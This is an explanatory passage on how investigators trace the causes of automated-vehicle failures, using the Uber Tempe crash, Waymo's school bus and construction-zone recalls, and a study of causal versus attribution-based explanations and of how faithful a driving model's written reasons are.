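The car planned to steer around the pedestrian 1.5 s before impact, but by 1.2 s that was no longer possible. A written rule then suppressed braking for one second, because Uber was worried about hard braking for false alarms. When that second ended, another rule ruled out full braking because it could no longer prevent the collision, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. The operator had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before impact and steered 0.02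 s before it, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

#### Which of these mattered most?

The changing classes in the log may not be the best place to look for the cause. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that the car could have stopped in time even with the wrong class, if the software had kept the woman's earlier positions and predicted that she would go on crossing. When the software first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 s before impact, the car was still about 50 m away. Uber's software allowed braking to build up by 5 m/s² each second, to a maximum of 7 m/s². Under those limits, a car travelling at 44.6 mph needs about 42 m to stop.

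At 1.2 s before impact, the car had only about 22 m left to travel. Even without the one-second delay, braking within the same limits would have left it travelling at 30 to 35 mph when it hit her. The path prediction probably did more to cause this crash than the delay did, although the delay looks like the worst decision in the log.

Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its braking system on, assuming perfect sensors. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

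After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes and to allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. It also removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version braked more than 4 s before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. This is good evidence for the new version as a whole, but it doesn't show which change was responsible, because the new version also classified the woman correctly from 88 m away. Engineers could isolate the effect of the rule about earlier positions by replaying the crash with the original classifications and changing only that rule.

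The NTSB gave two reasons why the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The design did not allow for pedestrians away from crosswalks, and identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system. Neither explains what in the lidar data looked like a vehicle. The investigators could explain the written rules far more precisely than the classifications.

### The same crash with a single network

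Some developers train a single end-to-end network to turn sensor data directly into steering and braking commands. The network may have no internal value that represents a bicycle or a predicted path.

| Finding in Tempe | Could investigators have made it with a single network? |
|---|---|
| The system detected the woman 5.6 s before impact. | Only indirectly, by removing her from the recording and seeing when the output first changes |
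| Her class kept changing. | No, unless the network also produced classes |
| The software discarded her earlier positions. | Not from the code. They could test whether changing earlier frames affects the output. |
| The design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. | Perhaps, by searching the training data for such people |
| A rule delayed braking by one second. | Only if engineers had kept that rule outside the network |
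| Volvo's emergency braking was off. | Yes |
| The operator was distracted, and Uber rarely checked on its operators. | Yes |

If the car had been driven by a single network, the NTSB could still have made its findings about Uber as an organisation, which were a large part of its case. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators had reported meeting pedestrians in the middle of the block, so the company should have expected one. But an investigator could not have read the rule about earlier positions in a design document. She would have had to suspect that something like it existed and then devise a test.

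Developers can recover part of the log by training the network to output objects and predicted paths as well as steering. Investigators would then have to check that the steering depends on these additional outputs, because a network could detect a pedestrian correctly and still steer without taking the pedestrian into account.

### Robotaxis and school buses

In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Media reports prompted the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, to open an investigation that October, recorded in NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

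In a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why some of its cars had stopped for school buses and then driven on. The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the system sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the feature made the car drive on. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

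On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No". The car and five other vehicles drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and nobody was hurt.

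These facts are official but preliminary, and the NTSB has not determined a probable cause. They still show why investigators have to look for the cause behind the visible behavior. In both the autumn incidents and the January one, a car passed a stopped bus, but the January car had sent a request for help and received a wrong response. The November correction could have worked as Waymo intended and still not prevented the January incident. Investigators could distinguish the two kinds of failure because they had the request and the response. EXP-09 covers this kind of interaction.

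In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the correction had worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that school authorities had documented 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no school bus citations since March. A car can pass a school bus illegally without receiving a citation, so a lack of citations would be encouraging but would not prove that the correction had worked.

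### Why a ranked list is not a causal chain

Waymo explained the autumn incidents as a chain of causes. A new prediction method led the software to calculate wrongly that the car was blocking the bus, and this error triggered a function that moved the car. A feature attribution for the same event might rank the bus, the stop arm and the car behind by importance, but it would not show that the prediction method had changed or how the change affected the later steps.

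In *Output Type Before Quality* (2026), Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA argue that car safety standards require the chain. They examined four documents. ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electronics and software. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system is not good enough for the situation. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles and describes how a triggering condition activates a fault or weakness, which produces an AI error that can spread through the system. AMLAS is guidance on machine learning safety from the University of York.

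The researchers turned these documents into 19 criteria for seven stages of a system's life. At the stage of incident investigation, an explanation should:

- locate the fault
- distinguish the root cause from a symptom
- show whether the trigger was a known or an unknown one
- help engineers update the argument that the system is safe

They then scored six types of explanation on whether their output could meet each criterion even in principle, giving 2 points for yes, 1 for partly and 0 for no. For incident investigation, which had a maximum score of 8, the best causal method scored 4 points more than the best of the others. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, is the method that researchers on automated driving recommend most often, but it cannot locate a fault because it only lists inputs, without any links between them.

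A failure can be hard to explain when the records omit links in the causal chain. Suppose that in 100 of 1,000 recorded scenes, a loose camera connector both overexposes the picture and drops frames, and the car brakes late in 30 of them (30%). In the other 900 scenes, the picture is normal and the car brakes late in 9 (1%). The records include the exposure but not the state of the connector or the dropped frames. Because late braking is much more common when the picture is overexposed, a model trained to predict it from these records will rely heavily on exposure, and exposure will rank near the top of the model's inputs by importance.

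An engineer who corrects the exposure in software will be disappointed. The connector still drops frames, and the car still brakes late in 39 scenes. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl,

P(late | normal exposure) = 9/900 = 1.0%, but

P(late | do(normal exposure)) = 39/1,000 = 3.9%.

The first line describes scenes in which the exposure happened to be normal. In the second, "do" means that someone sets the exposure to normal and changes nothing else. Improving the ranking cannot turn the first figure into the second, because the answer depends on the connector.

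#### How strictly to read "causal"

The result depends on how Priyadershi and colleagues interpret "causal". They state that when a standard calls for causal evidence, they require evidence about interventions, in Pearl's sense. Engineers also use "causal" for any well-reasoned account of how something happened, and the researchers accept that other readings would favour particular methods less. They also scored the methods themselves and have not yet used outside raters.

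The strict reading is the right one for accident investigation because investigators recommend changes, which are interventions. A recommendation to correct the exposure would have been useless, even if it was well reasoned.

#### A test on driving clips

A method can produce the right type of output and still get the answer wrong. Priyadershi and colleagues tried three methods on 1,996 real driving clips. They compared how an NVIDIA driving model handled each clip with how it handled 39 disturbed versions. The seven types of disturbance were brightness, darkness, image noise, fog, rain, motion blur and a blocked sensor.

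One study used SHAP on a second model, which predicted how far each disturbance would shift the car's planned path. It focused mainly on silent failures, in which the end of the path moved by more than 1 m but the driving model's written reason stayed the same. SHAP ranked the active disturbance among the top five inputs in 52.9% of matched silent failures. The second model accounted for only about 12% of the variation in the path, so its poor fit may explain part of that result.

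The causal method built a graph with arrows from causes to effects. It linked three of the seven disturbance types (brightness, darkness and noise) to the planned path. With a looser statistical threshold it also linked fog, but it never linked the other three. When the researchers tried to identify the disturbance from its later effects, as an investigator would have to, they were right 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for always guessing the most common disturbance.

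In one clip, the car approached a stop signal at low speed, and extra brightness moved its path by 32 m. SHAP ranked brightness eighth, the causal method identified a symptom, and the written reason did not change, so an investigator with all three explanations would have missed the cause.

A much simpler method, comparing the disturbed clips with the originals, showed an effect for all seven types of disturbance. This comparison is an experiment, because Priyadershi and colleagues added each disturbance themselves and kept the rest of the clip the same. It is therefore stronger than correlational evidence, which is how they class it. An investigator can do something similar by editing the recording of a crash, for example to remove glare, and running the network on the edited version. However, she has to guess what the scene would have looked like without the glare, whereas the researchers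 had the original clips.

### Written reasons from driving models

The NVIDIA model is one of a newer kind that writes a short reason along with its driving plan, giving an action, a target and a justification, such as "slow down", "pedestrian", "crossing from the left". Investigators could read a log of these reasons far more quickly than a log of weights and pixels, but whether they should believe it depends on how faithfully the reasons reflect the way the model produced its plan.

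In the driving clips, the model often gave the same written reason even when its planned path changed greatly. Priyadershi and colleagues looked at the quarter of disturbed clips with the largest shifts in the planned path, all of more than about 15 m. Some part of the written reason changed in only 48.4% of them.

A model may give the same reason, such as "stop for the red light", for a good plan and a clumsy one. The reason may be true in both cases, but it cannot explain why the plans differ, which is what an investigator wants to know. The model's reasons also come from a vocabulary fixed in training, so if that vocabulary has no term for glare, the log will never list glare as a cause.

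The written reasons may be more useful as a warning sign. Earlier work by two of the same researchers found a correlation of 0.99 between how consistent the reasons were and how safe the planned paths were, so a sudden change in the reasons is a good place to start investigating a failure. The correlation does not establish that the reasons describe the computation that produced the path, since a disturbance could affect the two separately.

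Investigators can test a logged reason by editing the recording. If the logged reason for slowing down is a pedestrian on the left, and the car still slows down when they remove her from the recording, she was not the reason, or not the only one. All these figures come from one model, and another model's reasons might be more or less faithful.

### Patching the code or retraining the model

Once investigators find the cause of a failure, somebody has to correct it. In conventional software, a programmer can change the limit in the braking rule from 1.2 to 2.0 by editing one line. A reviewer can compare the two versions, trace the line to its requirement and see which tests to repeat.

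Even a traceable patch can affect other parts of the software. Waymo's feature for not blocking buses existed before August 2025 and caused no trouble of this kind until another part of the software began sending it different predictions. Waymo's filing does not state whether those predictions came from a learned model. Either way, reviewers could have missed the problem if they examined only the changed part and not the other parts that used its output.

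That question has no useful answer after retraining, which can change every weight, so engineers have to compare how the old and new networks behave. Suppose the old braking network makes 100 errors on 10,000 test scenes and the retrained one makes 80 (again, the numbers are illustrative). Retraining may have corrected 50 old errors and introduced 30 new ones. The engineers should examine the 30 scenes with new errors one by one. If most of them show motorcycles at dusk, retraining has replaced one pattern of failure with another.

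Engineers can test a retrained network better on new scenes that share the crash's suspected cause than on the crash scene itself. If they add the crash scene to the training data, the network may learn that one scene and little else. For Tempe, the new scenes might show people with bicycles, shopping trolleys or wheelchairs crossing away from crosswalks at night, at various speeds and distances.

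After a failure, engineers sometimes don't know which repair to make. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns Waymo cars that drove into freeway construction zones. Waymo said this happened because the cars wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. A patch may be enough if the priorities are written rules, but a learned model that failed to recognise the zone probably needs more examples and retraining.

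Until a repair is ready, a company can narrow the operational design domain (ODD). According to NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on the construction zone problem. NHTSA records in a separate recall that Waymo tightened its cars' weather limits and updated their maps when they were at risk of driving into standing water on faster roads. Such a restriction is easy to review because it is written down, and it does not change the model's weights. But it protects people only if the system can detect when it has reached the limit. A car that cannot recognise a construction zone cannot reliably stay out of one, though a map is enough to keep it off freeways.
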